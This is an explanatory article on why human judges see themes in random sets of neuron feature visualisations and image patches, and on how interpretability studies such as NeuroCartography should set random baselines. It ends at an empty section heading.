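# Why people see coherent patterns in random collections of feature visualisations, and how to set interpretability baselines

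## What judges are shown and why a baseline is needed

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a trained neural network do. For networks that classify images, a common method is to pick one part, collect the images that activate it most strongly, and look for a common theme. A network has thousands of such parts, so researchers often pay other people to judge the images, then report how often those judges saw a theme. But people also see themes in images chosen at random, and a study that does not measure how often this happens can badly overstate how much of the network is understandable.

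*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports trials of this kind with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The trials tested whether people would recognise the clusters made by the NeuroCartography program, which groups neurons that respond to the same thing. Each screen showed small crops of photographs for six neurons. Workers knew that the six were either all random or included a cluster of three to five related neurons. They had to select the neurons that belonged together, if any did, and give the cluster a short label. On some screens, five neurons came from one cluster and the sixth came from elsewhere in the network. On others, all six were chosen at random, and the right answer was to select none.

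### How researchers make the images

A *unit* is the part of the network under study. The simplest unit is a neuron, which takes in numbers from the previous layer and returns one number, its activation. The activation is high when the input contains whatever the neuron responds to. In a convolutional network, the kind used in most of this work, the same neuron runs over hundreds of overlapping patches of the image, producing a grid of activations called an activation map. A neuron taken across all its positions is called a channel. A unit can also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives a simple example in which adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produces a direction whose picture is a black-and-white mosaic.

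Most examples here come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Names such as mixed4a refer to layers of InceptionV1.

Example patches are cropped from real photographs. The researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit, and crops the relevant region from those at the top. Park and colleagues ranked all of ImageNet by the highest value in a neuron's activation map and used the top 200 photographs to compare neurons. That is one photograph in 6,000, so the selection shows only what activates the neuron most strongly. The patches that Olah and colleagues print for unit 143 in layer mixed4a mostly show dog fur, but one shows a spoon whose texture and colour are close enough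 to fur to activate the unit.

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image. The procedure starts from random noise and computes how the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. If *x* is the image, *a*(*x*) the activation and *η* a small step size, each step in its simplest form is

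*x* ← *x* + *η* ∇*a*(*x*).

Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps and a more elaborate update rule. With an extra term that pushes several images to differ from one another, the procedure produces images of several types of ball for unit 9 in layer mixed5a.

Without further constraints, optimising an image to activate a unit mostly yields high-frequency noise, which activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognisable to a person. Researchers therefore shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step, or penalise fine-grained noise, or use a second model that has learned what natural images look like. These constraints are there partly to make the pictures look natural, which matters when the pictures are shown to judges. Olah and colleagues warn that when a learned model of natural images is used, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the added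 model.

### What a shared theme is evidence for

When the images for a unit share a theme, researchers tend to take this as evidence that the unit represents one thing, and they call it a dog-face unit or a curve unit. This conflates three claims: that the images share a theme, that the unit responds to that theme in general, and that the network uses the unit's response to reach its answer. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a judge who sees only the images can assess only the first.

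Whether the unit responds to the theme in general depends on images that the judge never sees. For example, a single visualisation of unit 143 shows eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might well conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of visualisations includes some without eyes, and together with the patches it suggests that the unit responds to fur texture instead. Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they have no single theme. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars, but a judge who saw only the cats would report a clear theme. An optimised image can also be unlike anything that normally excites the unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár in which a neuron responds to images of random static but its "optimal" image is a plain grey square.

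A more direct test uses photographs in which people have already marked, pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. The survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) describes one version, Network Dissection. It compares the region where a unit is highly active with the region people marked for a concept, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two regions cover. If the result exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. This threshold is low, so a "detector" may fit its concept quite loosely.

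Whether the network uses the response is a causal question, and one way to answer it is ablation, which means switching a unit off and measuring what changes. Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a text model that tracked whether a passage's sentiment was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated it, and Leavitt and Morcos report that this had minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. Ablation can understate a unit's role, though, because other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the loss. In an earlier experiment, Leavitt and Morcos therefore discouraged networks during training from developing units that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks largely did not need such units, and some performed better with less selectivity.

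Sometimes the opposite is true, and the network clearly uses a response with no single theme. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found a detector in InceptionV1 that reacts both to the red stitching on a baseball and to the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". They then tried ten patches of this general kind on 1,000 images from the class in question, and the patches switched the answer to the intended class in about two images out of five. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether it worked merely by covering part of the picture.

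### Hits, false positives and the missing comparison

That patch of random noise provides a baseline, which is the score a procedure gives when the property it should detect is absent by construction. For judgements about themes, the baseline comes from random sets, which are collections of patches or visualisations from units or images chosen at random. Here, "absent by construction" means only that nobody selected the set for a common cause, so the pictures may still have something in common by chance.

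If a judge says for each set whether it has a theme, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Judge reports a theme | Judge reports no theme |
|---|---|---|
| **Theme present** | Hit | Miss |
| **Theme absent (random set)** | False positive | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of sets that have a theme. The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of random sets. A study needs both, since a judge who always answers "yes" has a hit rate of 100%.

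The same table works for single items within a set, and Park and colleagues define their errors this way. A worker who selects four of five related neurons and leaves the intruder unselected has four hits, one miss and one correct rejection. False-positive rates for items and for whole sets are different quantities, so comparing two studies requires knowing which one each study used.

The chance level is a separate quantity, the score a judge would get by guessing without looking at the images. It depends on the design of the task. If the judge must choose between two options that are equally likely to be correct, the chance level is 50%. An open question such as "do these images share a theme?" has no fixed chance level, because a guesser can say "yes" as often as they like. The only way to find out how often people see a theme in random sets is to show them some and count the "yes" answers.

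Suppose a paper reports that judges found 80 of 100 units interpretable. Assume that the judges never miss a real theme, and that a unit without one looks to them like a random set. If they report a theme in 5% of random sets, about 79 of the units have a real theme, and the judges approved one more by mistake. If they report a theme in 75% of random sets, only 20 units have a real theme, and the judges approved 60 of the other 80 by mistake. The 80% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether people can understand most of the network.

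Park and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 30.6% on their random sets, counting neurons that workers included in a group. Using that figure in another study would be risky. As they point out, people differ in how similar neurons must be before they group them, and the wording of the question and the choice of images could plausibly shift the rate too. The judges who rate the units should also rate the random sets, under the same instructions and ideally without knowing which is which.

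### The call for null hypotheses, and what followed

In 2020, studies of single units that relied on visual inspection alone were easy to find, and Leavitt and Morcos criticised them at length. They argued that a striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They compared visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots, because a researcher can read existing beliefs into the images and pick out examples that fit. They objected that studies often did not state a null hypothesis, a description of the results to expect if the claimed effect did not exist. One of their examples was the prediction "we should find feature-selective neurons", which does not specify how many such neurons would turn up by chance, or how far the count would have to exceed that number to be meaningful.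 They also noted that many methods were claimed to help people understand networks, but few of the studies ran controlled experiments with people.

The strongest evidence in their position paper concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after they reset all the network's parameters. In many cases a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, gave very similar pictures. The maps looked sensible because people find edges meaningful. This shows that a map can still look plausible after the network has lost everything the map was supposed to explain, but it does not establish that judges over-report themes in patches or feature visualisations.

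In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered InceptionV1 so that its feature visualisations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Doing this requires control over the network, but they also found that an unaltered InceptionV1 processes visualisations quite differently from natural images through most of its layers. They recommend using visualisations to explore hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

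Much of the 2020 complaint is now out of date. Geirhos and colleagues cite several human studies from 2020 to 2024, in which people often struggled to make sense of feature visualisations. Comparison with something random has also become more common. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes significance tests against random or naive explanations as a common strategy and lists 15 papers that report them. For methods that extract concepts from a network, these tests typically check whether the concepts carry more information than randomly sampled ones. Such tests are useful, but they do not measure how often a person would see a theme in random images.

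The most forceful recent statement of the problem is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "significant" activity because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It also reports a small experiment in which a simple classifier could predict to some extent, from the activations of an untrained language model, whether a film review was positive. It proposes running the same analysis on an explicit alternative, such as the same architecture with random weights. It also warns against assuming that a network uses the information it encodes, an assumption that ablation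 tries to test.

Researchers have not yet agreed on what the comparison should be. *Null importance* (2026) argues that similar-looking methods may define "zero importance" differently, and that a method's statistic may not identify the kind of irrelevance the method targets. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists the lack of objective measures of interpretability quality as a challenge and suggests that statisticians develop multiple-testing corrections for screening thousands of neurons. Such corrections are needed because, if judges report a theme in 5% of units that have none, a screen of 10,000 such units will return about 500 that look interpretable.

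## The experiment that counted false patterns in random sets

Park and colleagues present the 30.6% from their random sets as a sign of "how easy it is for humans to find spurious patterns where none exist". That conclusion is reasonable, but the number is hard to reuse because they don't fully explain what they counted.

### How the trial worked

The researchers prepared 99 sets of six neurons. About 43 combined five neurons from one of the program's clusters with an intruder. In about 43 more, the researchers had picked the five related neurons by hand. The remaining 14 or so were random.

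The hand-picked clusters show how workers do when the researchers think the theme is clear. The program finds clusters automatically, one layer at a time. It first groups neurons whose lists of top 200 photographs overlap. It measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of photographs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two neurons that share 40 photographs score 40/360, or 0.11. The program estimates this similarity with a fast approximate method, and with Park and colleagues' settings, it would group such a pair about 94% of the time.

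This loose criterion can group neurons for cars with neurons for roads, since cars and roads often appear in the same photographs. The program therefore splits the groups again by where in each photograph the neurons are active. Two neurons stay together if the program matches their active areas in at least one of up to 100 sampled photographs. Park and colleagues chose some of the settings because the patches in the resulting clusters looked coherent, so the method had already passed an informal visual check before any worker saw its output.

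The 99 sets made up nine questionnaires of 11 sets each. Workers in the United States earned $1 per questionnaire and took seven minutes on average, about 38 seconds per set. They knew only that a group, if there was one, had three to five members, so they could not just discard the least typical neuron. Earlier studies had asked people to find the intruder, but Park and colleagues asked for the group so that they could also count the related neurons that workers left out.

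In total, 244 workers made 3,374 judgements, about 34 per set. The paper also gives an average of 42 workers per questionnaire, which would make 4,158 judgements, and does not explain the difference. If the researchers discarded careless answers, the published rates come from a more careful group than the one they recruited.

The mix of sets may also have affected how often workers saw patterns in the random ones. A typical questionnaire had only one or two random sets, so a worker who noticed that most sets contained a group might have looked harder for one in the rest. A study with equal numbers of random and related sets could produce a different rate even with the same patches.

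### What the 30.6% counts

The main results were:

| Type of set | False-positive rate | Area under the curve | Label similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked cluster and intruder | 6.1% ± 1.2 | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.05 |
| NeuroCartography cluster and intruder | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| Six random neurons | 30.6% ± 3.1 | Not applicable | Not reported |

For sets with a cluster, the false-positive rate is the share of judgements in which the worker included the intruder in the group. A rate of 6.1% means workers made this mistake in about one judgement in 16.

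That definition does not directly apply to a random set, which has no cluster and therefore no single intruder. Park and colleagues call the measure a false-positive rate "for cluster inclusion predictions", which suggests that they counted every selected neuron as an error and divided by the number of neurons shown. But they do not say how they scored the random sets, so the 30.6% could instead be the share of judgements in which a worker reported any group.

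If the figure counts neurons, workers selected an average of 6 × 0.306 = 1.84 neurons per random set. Nobody following the instructions would select one or two, so this average must combine judgements with no selection and judgements with three to five. Let *g* be the share of judgements in which the worker saw a group, and *n* the average number of neurons in those groups. Then

0.306 = *g* × *n*/6, so *g* = 1.84/*n*.

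If the figure counts sets, *g* is simply 0.306, and the chance that any one neuron ends up in a group is 0.306 × *n*/6. The two interpretations give quite different results:

| Neurons selected when a worker saw a group | Sets with a false group, if 30.6% counts neurons | Neurons included, if 30.6% counts sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 15% |
| 4 | 46% | 20% |
| 5 | 37% | 26% |

People may therefore have seen a false group in anything from 31% to 61% of random sets, a range wide enough to change a study's conclusion. In the earlier example, judges approved 80 of 100 units, and we again assume that they never miss a real theme. If they also report a theme in 31% of random sets, about 71 of the units have a real theme. If that rate is 61%, only about 49 do.

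The margins of error give a hint about which interpretation is right. For a proportion *p* based on *N* independent yes-or-no decisions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

Each type of cluster makes up 43% of the sets, so each should have received about 1,450 judgements. With one decision per judgement, the formula gives margins of ±1.2 points for the hand-picked clusters and ±1.7 for the program's clusters, which match the published margins exactly. The random sets should have received about 470 judgements. Their published margin is narrower than the ±4.2 points the formula gives if the 30.6% is a percentage of sets, but wider than the ±1.7 points it gives if every neuron in every judgement is treated as an independent decision.

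Averaging the share of the six neurons that workers selected in each judgement can give a margin close to the published ±3.1 points. The margin is ±2.2 points if workers always chose groups of three, ±3.0 for groups of four and ±3.6 for groups of five. The published margin would therefore fit groups of about four, which would mean that workers saw a false group in a little under half of the random sets. This is weak evidence because it assumes that the random sets received their proportional share of the judgements. All of these margins also treat the judgements as independent, but the judgements cover only about 14 different random sets, so the real uncertainty is larger.

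It is unclear what the 30.6% is a percentage of, and anyone who cites it should say so. A new study can avoid this problem by publishing both how often judges reported a group in its random sets and how many items they put in the group.

### Why the rates for clusters and random sets are hard to compare

Park and colleagues compare the 30.6% with the 6.1% and 11.8% and conclude that both kinds of cluster did significantly better than the random baseline. If the 30.6% is a share of sets, the comparison mixes two different quantities. Even if it is a share of neurons, part of the gap comes from the context in which workers saw each neuron.

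An intruder appears beside five related neurons. If those five show dog faces and the intruder shows wheels, the contrast makes the intruder easy to reject. In a random set, the same wheel patches might appear beside a clock and some coins, and the same worker could reasonably group all three as "round things".

The instructions also widened the gap. They allowed at most five related neurons, so a worker who correctly selected all five members of a cluster could not also select the intruder. A random set has no real members, so every group that a worker reports adds three to five false positives.

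This matters because the gap between the false-positive rates for random sets and clusters can be large for a worker who cannot tell the two apart and zero for one who always can. An imaginary worker might report a group in every set, selecting exactly the right five neurons when there is a cluster and four that look vaguely alike when the set is random. Counting neurons, this worker's false-positive rate is 0% for clusters and 67% for random sets. A second worker, who selects the right five when there is a cluster and nothing when the set is random, has a rate of 0% in both conditions.

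The low rates for clusters still show that workers looked and that most intruders stood out, because a worker who selected four neurons in every set without looking would include 67% of intruders and 67% of random neurons. But testing whether people see themes more often when a theme exists would require comparing how often workers reported a group in each type of set, and the paper does not give those numbers.

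The way the researchers built the sets may also have helped workers find the intruder. All the neurons in each of the program's clusters belong to the same layer, while the intruder could come from anywhere in the network. Neurons in early layers often respond to simple features such as curves, and neurons in later layers to complex ones such as dog faces, so an intruder might stand out only because its patches were simpler or more complex than the others. The program also groups neurons that respond to the same places in the same photographs. The crops for two of these neurons might be nearly identical, and a worker could match them without recognising a general theme. Park and colleagues do not mention controlling for either possibility.

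### Agreement across workers

Because some people group neurons more readily than others, Park and colleagues also scored each neuron by the percentage of workers who included it in a group, counting only workers who saw a group in that set. If 20 workers saw a group and 18 of them selected a given neuron, its score is 90%.

A researcher could then pick a cut-off, say 50%, and treat every neuron above it as part of the cluster. A high cut-off would keep out nearly all the intruders but lose some real members, and a low cut-off would do the opposite. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real members above the cut-off against the share of intruders above it, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve summarises the result in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen cluster member has a higher score than a randomly chosen intruder, with ties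 counted as half. A value of 1 means that every member scored higher than every intruder, and scores unrelated to membership would give 0.5 on average.

The values of 0.97 for hand-picked clusters and 0.91 for the program's clusters are both high, but they do not clearly show that the hand-picked clusters were better, because their margins of ±0.04 overlap. These margins are only approximate, since the upper end for the hand-picked clusters would be 1.01, which is impossible. The false-positive rates of 6.1% ± 1.2 and 11.8% ± 1.7 differ more clearly, because their ranges do not overlap.

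The area of 0.91 suggests that the mistakes were concentrated in certain sets. If workers had selected every intruder at the same 12% rate, and had selected most of the real members, combining about 30 votes per set would have ranked almost every member above almost every intruder, and the area would have been close to 1. More likely, some clusters had a member that few workers thought belonged, or an intruder that happened to fit. An average over all sets doesn't show this, so a study should also publish its results for each set.

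The area under the curve also leaves out every worker who saw no group, so it measures only how well the remaining workers agree with the intended group. Suppose 34 people judge a set with a real cluster, 24 of them see nothing, and the other ten select exactly the right five neurons. Each member then scores 100% and the intruder scores 0%. If every set gave this result, the area would be a perfect 1, although 71% of the judgements missed the cluster.

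It can't provide a baseline for random sets either. Those sets have no real members, so there is nothing to plot on one axis, and Park and colleagues excluded them. The line marked "random choice" in their graph, with an area of 0.50, is the theoretical result of guessing, not a measurement from workers who saw the random sets.

### Agreement on labels

The labels that workers gave their groups provide another measure of agreement. If several people who cannot see one another's answers all write "dog faces", the theme is probably visible in the patches. Park and colleagues measured this agreement with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a language model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, or vector. Phrases with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, so "dots", "circles" and "round objects" count as similar although they share no words. For two labels with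 vectors *u* and *v*, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Labels from different clusters had an average similarity of 0.301, which served as the baseline. This is well above zero, perhaps because all the labels are short descriptions of things in photographs. Labels for the same set had an average similarity of 0.59 for hand-picked clusters and 0.51 for the program's clusters, so workers who saw a group in the same set tended to describe it in similar terms.

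The baseline compares labels for *different* sets, so it doesn't show how far people agree when they look at the same random pictures. Six random neurons may include three whose patches all happen to contain something round. Most people who see that set might then label it "circles", even though nobody had selected for that theme.

The study probably collected the labels needed to check this. Each random set received about 34 judgements, and 31% to 61% of those reported a false group, so there should be around 10 to 21 labels per set. If the average similarity of those labels were close to 0.30, workers would be inventing different themes, and agreement on labels would help to separate real themes from false ones. If it were close to 0.50, agreement would be poor evidence that the neurons had anything in common beyond those particular patches. Park and colleagues calculated label similarity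 for each set but published averages only for the two kinds of cluster.

### The follow-up in ConceptEvo

Several of the same researchers reused the design a year later in *ConceptEvo* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which studied how training changes what a network's neurons respond to. Their program places neurons from different networks and training stages in one space, so that neurons that respond to similar images lie close together. The human study tested whether neurons placed close together also looked alike to people.

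The researchers recruited 260 participants on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them nine sets. Each set showed six neurons with nine example images per neuron. Five of the neurons belonged together and one was an intruder. The experiment compared four kinds of groups: hand-picked, from a single fully trained network, from one network at different stages of training, and from a mix of networks and stages. The area under the curve was 0.90 for the single trained network and fell only to 0.86 when the groups mixed networks and stages.

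None of the four conditions in the ConceptEvo study consisted of random sets, so the study can't measure how often people report a group when there is none. Its participants also had no reason to expect a random set. Park and colleagues told them that some of the patches formed a concept and others were random, without telling them how many, whereas the 2021 instructions had warned workers that a whole set might be random.

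The lack of a random baseline for the human judges is a little surprising, because another experiment in the same paper has one. The researchers reset selected neurons to their behaviour at an earlier stage of training and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. It fell further when they reset the neurons their method ranked as most important than when they reset neurons chosen at random.

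The label results suggest that agreement scores do not transfer well between studies. The baseline, the average similarity between labels of different concepts, was 0.28, close to the earlier 0.301. But labels for hand-picked groups had an average similarity of 0.455, compared with 0.59 in 2021, so they exceeded the baseline by less than 0.18 rather than by 0.29. The networks, the participants and the hand-picked groups all differed between the studies, so it is impossible to say which caused the change. The program's groups scored 0.40 in the two conditions that stayed within one network and 0.38 when the groups mixed networks.

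ConceptEvo also reports 10,950 decisions about whether a neuron belonged in its set, but 260 participants, nine sets and six neurons per set should give 14,040.

More recent work on paid judges addresses other weaknesses. *Beyond Top Activations*, which studies judges who check written explanations of neurons, criticises existing procedures for being noisy and costly, and for typically showing only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. One of its remedies is to show judges more informative inputs. This helps test whether an explanation holds for a wider range of inputs, but it doesn't measure how often people find a theme in unrelated images. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the all-random condition with image patches since 2021. Unless someone has, the 30.6% rests on about 14 sets from one network.

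## Why unrelated images seem to share a theme

Workers in the NeuroCartography trial saw a false group in somewhere between 31% and 61% of the random sets. Four causes could explain a rate that high. Images can be alike in so many ways that some resemblance often turns up by chance. The images may also share real features that come from the photographs or the method rather than from the units under study. People readily see objects and patterns in random material, and judges who expect a theme accept weaker evidence for one.

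The trial did not separate these causes, which need different remedies. For example, asking judges to be stricter does not help when six patches really do all show fur. Only one cause, resemblance that is real but irrelevant, has direct evidence from inside image networks, and that evidence comes from the networks' neurons, not from judges. Support for the other causes comes from arithmetic and from experiments with other kinds of images.

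### Many possible themes

A judge looking for a theme usually has no particular one in mind. Any shared colour, shape, texture, object or setting counts, so unrelated images can match by chance in many ways.

Suppose a random set has six patches. Take one attribute, such as "contains something round", and suppose each patch has it with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that three particular patches all have it is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But there are 20 ways to choose three patches from six, and larger groups count too. The probability that at least three of the six have the attribute is

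*q* = 1 − (0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 15 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴) = 0.016.

That is only 1.6%, but the judge would accept other attributes as well. If there are *m* candidate attributes, all independent, the probability that three or more patches share at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. With 20 attributes this is 27%, and with 50 it is 55%. The result also depends heavily on how many patches must match:

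| Patches that must share an attribute | One given attribute | Any of 20 attributes | Any of 50 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 1.6% | 27% | 55% |
| At least 4 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 6% |
| At least 5 | 0.006% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The NeuroCartography trial allowed groups of three, which corresponds to the top row.

This calculation is an illustration with invented inputs, and the result is very sensitive to them. With 50 attributes and groups of three, halving the probability of each attribute to 0.05 lowers the 55% to 11%, and doubling it to 0.2 raises it to 99%. Inputs could easily be chosen to give exactly 30.6%, so a match would prove nothing. Real attributes also tend to occur together, since a patch with fur is more likely to have ears, so there are fewer separate opportunities for a coincidental match with 50 real attributes than with 50 independent ones. Each item in the trial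 was also a neuron represented by several crops, so a coincidence had to hold across most of those crops to be convincing. Still, the calculation shows that a judge with perfect eyesight and no bias could find something in common in a large share of random sets.

Telling judges to report only "real" similarity would not solve this, because someone still has to decide which similarities count. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, proved in 1969, makes this precise. It treats every possible collection of objects as a property that its members share. Three patches, two of dogs (A and B) and one of a wheel (C), form eight possible collections, including the empty one. The two dogs appear together in two of these, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Dog A and the wheel also appear together in two, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. By this count, dog A is as similar to the wheel as it is to dog B.

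A set of *n* objects has 2^*n* possible properties, and any two different objects share 2^(*n*−2) of them. With six patches, every pair shares 16 of the 64 properties and every group of three shares eight, whatever the patches show. The ugly duckling theorem is named after Andersen's story because, by this measure, a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

Nobody would call {A, C}, which means "the first dog or the wheel", a theme, so the theorem cannot predict how often people will report one. It does imply that similarity depends on a prior choice about which properties matter. The psychologists Murphy and Medin gave the example of a plum and a lawnmower, which both weigh less than 10,000 kg, can be dropped and cannot hear well. Medin and colleagues later noted that a barber's pole is more like a zebra than a horse is, if stripes matter enough.

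A judge can choose which features matter separately for each set of images, and can notice three striped patches before deciding that stripes matter. Statisticians call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the tightest cluster of holes.

The remedy is to choose the theme before looking at the images that test it. For example, one judge could write a label after seeing half of a unit's images, and a second judge could use that label to predict which new images activate the unit. A label that describes a coincidence in the first half should predict the new images poorly. Model-Guided Importance Sampling, which *Beyond Top Activations* uses to pick informative images, could help choose the new ones. An easier change is to raise the minimum group size, although this also loses real groups in which one or two members look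 odd. The NeuroCartography trial used the same minimum throughout, so it can't show how much a higher one would have helped.

### Resemblance that is real but irrelevant

A judge who reports a theme in a random set is sometimes describing the images correctly, because images can share a theme that nobody selected them for.

Some shared themes come from the training photographs. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of dog. If every class had the same number of photographs, 12% would show dogs, and about 2.6% of random sets of six would contain three or more dog photographs. This effect is small on its own, but the proportion of dogs can be much higher among a network's units or within a single class.

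The ConceptEvo study gives an example of each. Park and colleagues deliberately trained two networks badly by setting the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each training step, to five times the recommended value. In the last convolutional layer of one network, VGG16, almost all the neurons responded mainly to the backgrounds of images. In the other, ConvNeXt, more than 30% did. If exactly 30% of a layer's neurons respond to backgrounds, 26% of random sets of six neurons from that layer will include at least three that do, and a judge who grouped those three would be right about what they had in common.

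These were failed networks with very low accuracy, so they are an extreme case, but they suggest that the rate of false groups depends on the network. Park and colleagues also measured how varied the neurons were, using the differential entropy of their positions in ConceptEvo's shared space, which is higher when the neurons are more spread out. In a well-trained VGG16 the value rose from 1.10 to 2.09 over training, and in the badly trained one it fell from 1.89 to −1.80. Random sets from the less varied network would probably look more coherent. A researcher who compares two networks therefore needs random sets from both, since a single baseline could make the less varied network look more interpretable than it is.

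Choosing photographs at random from within a single class does not remove shared themes, as the "bow tie" class shows. Park and colleagues looked for changes in neurons during training that helped a network recognise this class, and were surprised to find many changes towards hands, necks and faces. One neuron that had responded to orange circles came to respond to hands, and this change favoured the correct answer for 92% of bow tie images. The researchers inspected the photographs and found that over 70% showed a person wearing the bow tie. If the share were exactly 70%, 93% of random sets of six photographs would include at least three with a person, and 42% would include at least five. A judge shown such a set could easily report "people" as the theme.

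A shared feature may also have nothing to do with the subject of the photograph. NeuroCartography found neurons that respond to watermarks, which can appear on a photograph of a car, a dog or a pineapple. Randomly chosen neurons can also seem related because they come from the same layer. Six from an early layer may all respond to simple lines or textures, and a judge could fairly group them as "stripes".

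Feature visualisations of unrelated units can also share colours, smooth curves and repeated motifs because the same optimisation procedure and constraints produce all the images in a study. A judge who reports "swirling patterns" might be describing an effect of the procedure. This is an inference from how researchers make the images, and neither the NeuroCartography trial nor the ConceptEvo study can test it, because both showed judges crops of real photographs.

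Researchers can deal with this kind of resemblance by drawing the random sets from the same layers and classes as the units they are testing. This may well raise the false-positive rate on random sets, because the items in each set will be more alike, but it makes researchers less likely to credit a unit with a theme that any other unit in the layer would also have shown. Asking judges to name the theme helps too. If they label many random sets "dogs" or "background", researchers can see where the resemblance comes from.

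### Seeing patterns in noise

Images with nothing in common can still seem to share a theme, and psychologists have several overlapping terms for this. *Apophenia* is the tendency to see meaningful connections between unrelated things. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad introduced the term in 1958 in his work on the early stages of schizophrenia, but the tendency is also common in healthy people. *Pareidolia* is the form of apophenia in which someone perceives a specific thing in a vague image or sound, such as a face in a cloud. The *clustering illusion* is the tendency to mistake the clumps in a small random sample for a real pattern.

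During the Second World War, many Londoners developed theories about where German missiles were falling. R. D. Clarke showed in 1946 that the pattern of impacts closely fitted a random distribution. People had expected random impacts to be more evenly spread than they are.

The same mistake is easy to make with a set of six images. Suppose each image is equally likely to belong to any of ten categories. At least two images will share a category in 85% of sets, and at least three will in 16%. A judge who expects a random set to contain images from six different categories will see most random sets as suspiciously orderly.

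Pareidolia, which affects single images, is probably a greater problem for feature visualisations than for crops of photographs. Few people will mistake a sharp photograph of a wheel for something else, but an optimised image is often ambiguous. Rogowitz and Voss found in 1990 that people named more animals, faces and imaginary creatures in cloud-like shapes when the outlines were less jagged. Researchers constrain feature visualisations to suppress fine-grained noise, which could have a similar effect, although the study of cloud-like shapes is only indirect evidence for this.

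The clearest demonstrations of pareidolia use images with no content. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed observers white noise, in which the brightness of each pixel is random. In one experiment the observers firmly believed they saw the letter S, and in another they believed they saw a smile on a face.

The researchers then used a method called reverse correlation to work out what the observers had responded to. In its simplest form, the method averages all the noise images that drew a "yes", averages all those that drew a "no", and subtracts one from the other:

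*T* = mean(images answered "yes") − mean(images answered "no").

If the answers had nothing to do with the images, *T* would approach a uniform grey as the number of trials grew. If people say "yes" slightly more often when dark pixels happen to fall along the shape of an S, an S gradually appears in *T*. Gosselin and Schyns used this method to produce pictures of what their observers had in mind.

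A later experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns recovered rough outlines of faces in the same way. According to the blog cogsci.nl, participants seem to have compared each image with a mental template of a face, and some patches of noise happened to match the template slightly better than others. These false positives depend on accidental features of the image rather than on arbitrary guessing, so two people with similar templates could respond to the same features.

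Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, measured how often people see such patterns in pure noise. They showed participants (20, according to CBS News) noise images after leading them to believe that half contained faces or letters. According to HowStuffWorks' *Pareidolia*, participants reported a face in 34% of the noise images, and a brain region that responds to faces became active when they did. The similarity to the NeuroCartography figure of 30.6% is a coincidence, because Liu and colleagues counted single images in which people saw a face, while NeuroCartography counted either neurons or sets.

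Some noise images probably cause more false detections than others. In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) had hundreds of observers rate 480 noise images so that they could relate false detections to the features of particular images. Their design suggests that a baseline study should use many random sets. With only about 14, as in the NeuroCartography trial, two or three unusually suggestive sets could noticeably change the average.

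Participants in the noise experiments looked for a named target in one meaningless image at a time, while someone judging a network compares several clear patches and may report any theme. The experiments show that people can sincerely report seeing something that isn't there, but because the tasks differ, we can't use their rates to estimate how often people will see a theme in a random set of patches.

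No study design can stop people from perceiving patterns, but researchers can reduce the effect. They can show crops of real photographs beside each visualisation, so that a judge who sees a face in the optimised image can check whether the photographs also contain faces. They can also ask a second judge to match labels to images without knowing which label belongs to which unit. They can then use random sets to measure the effect that remains.

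### Expecting a theme

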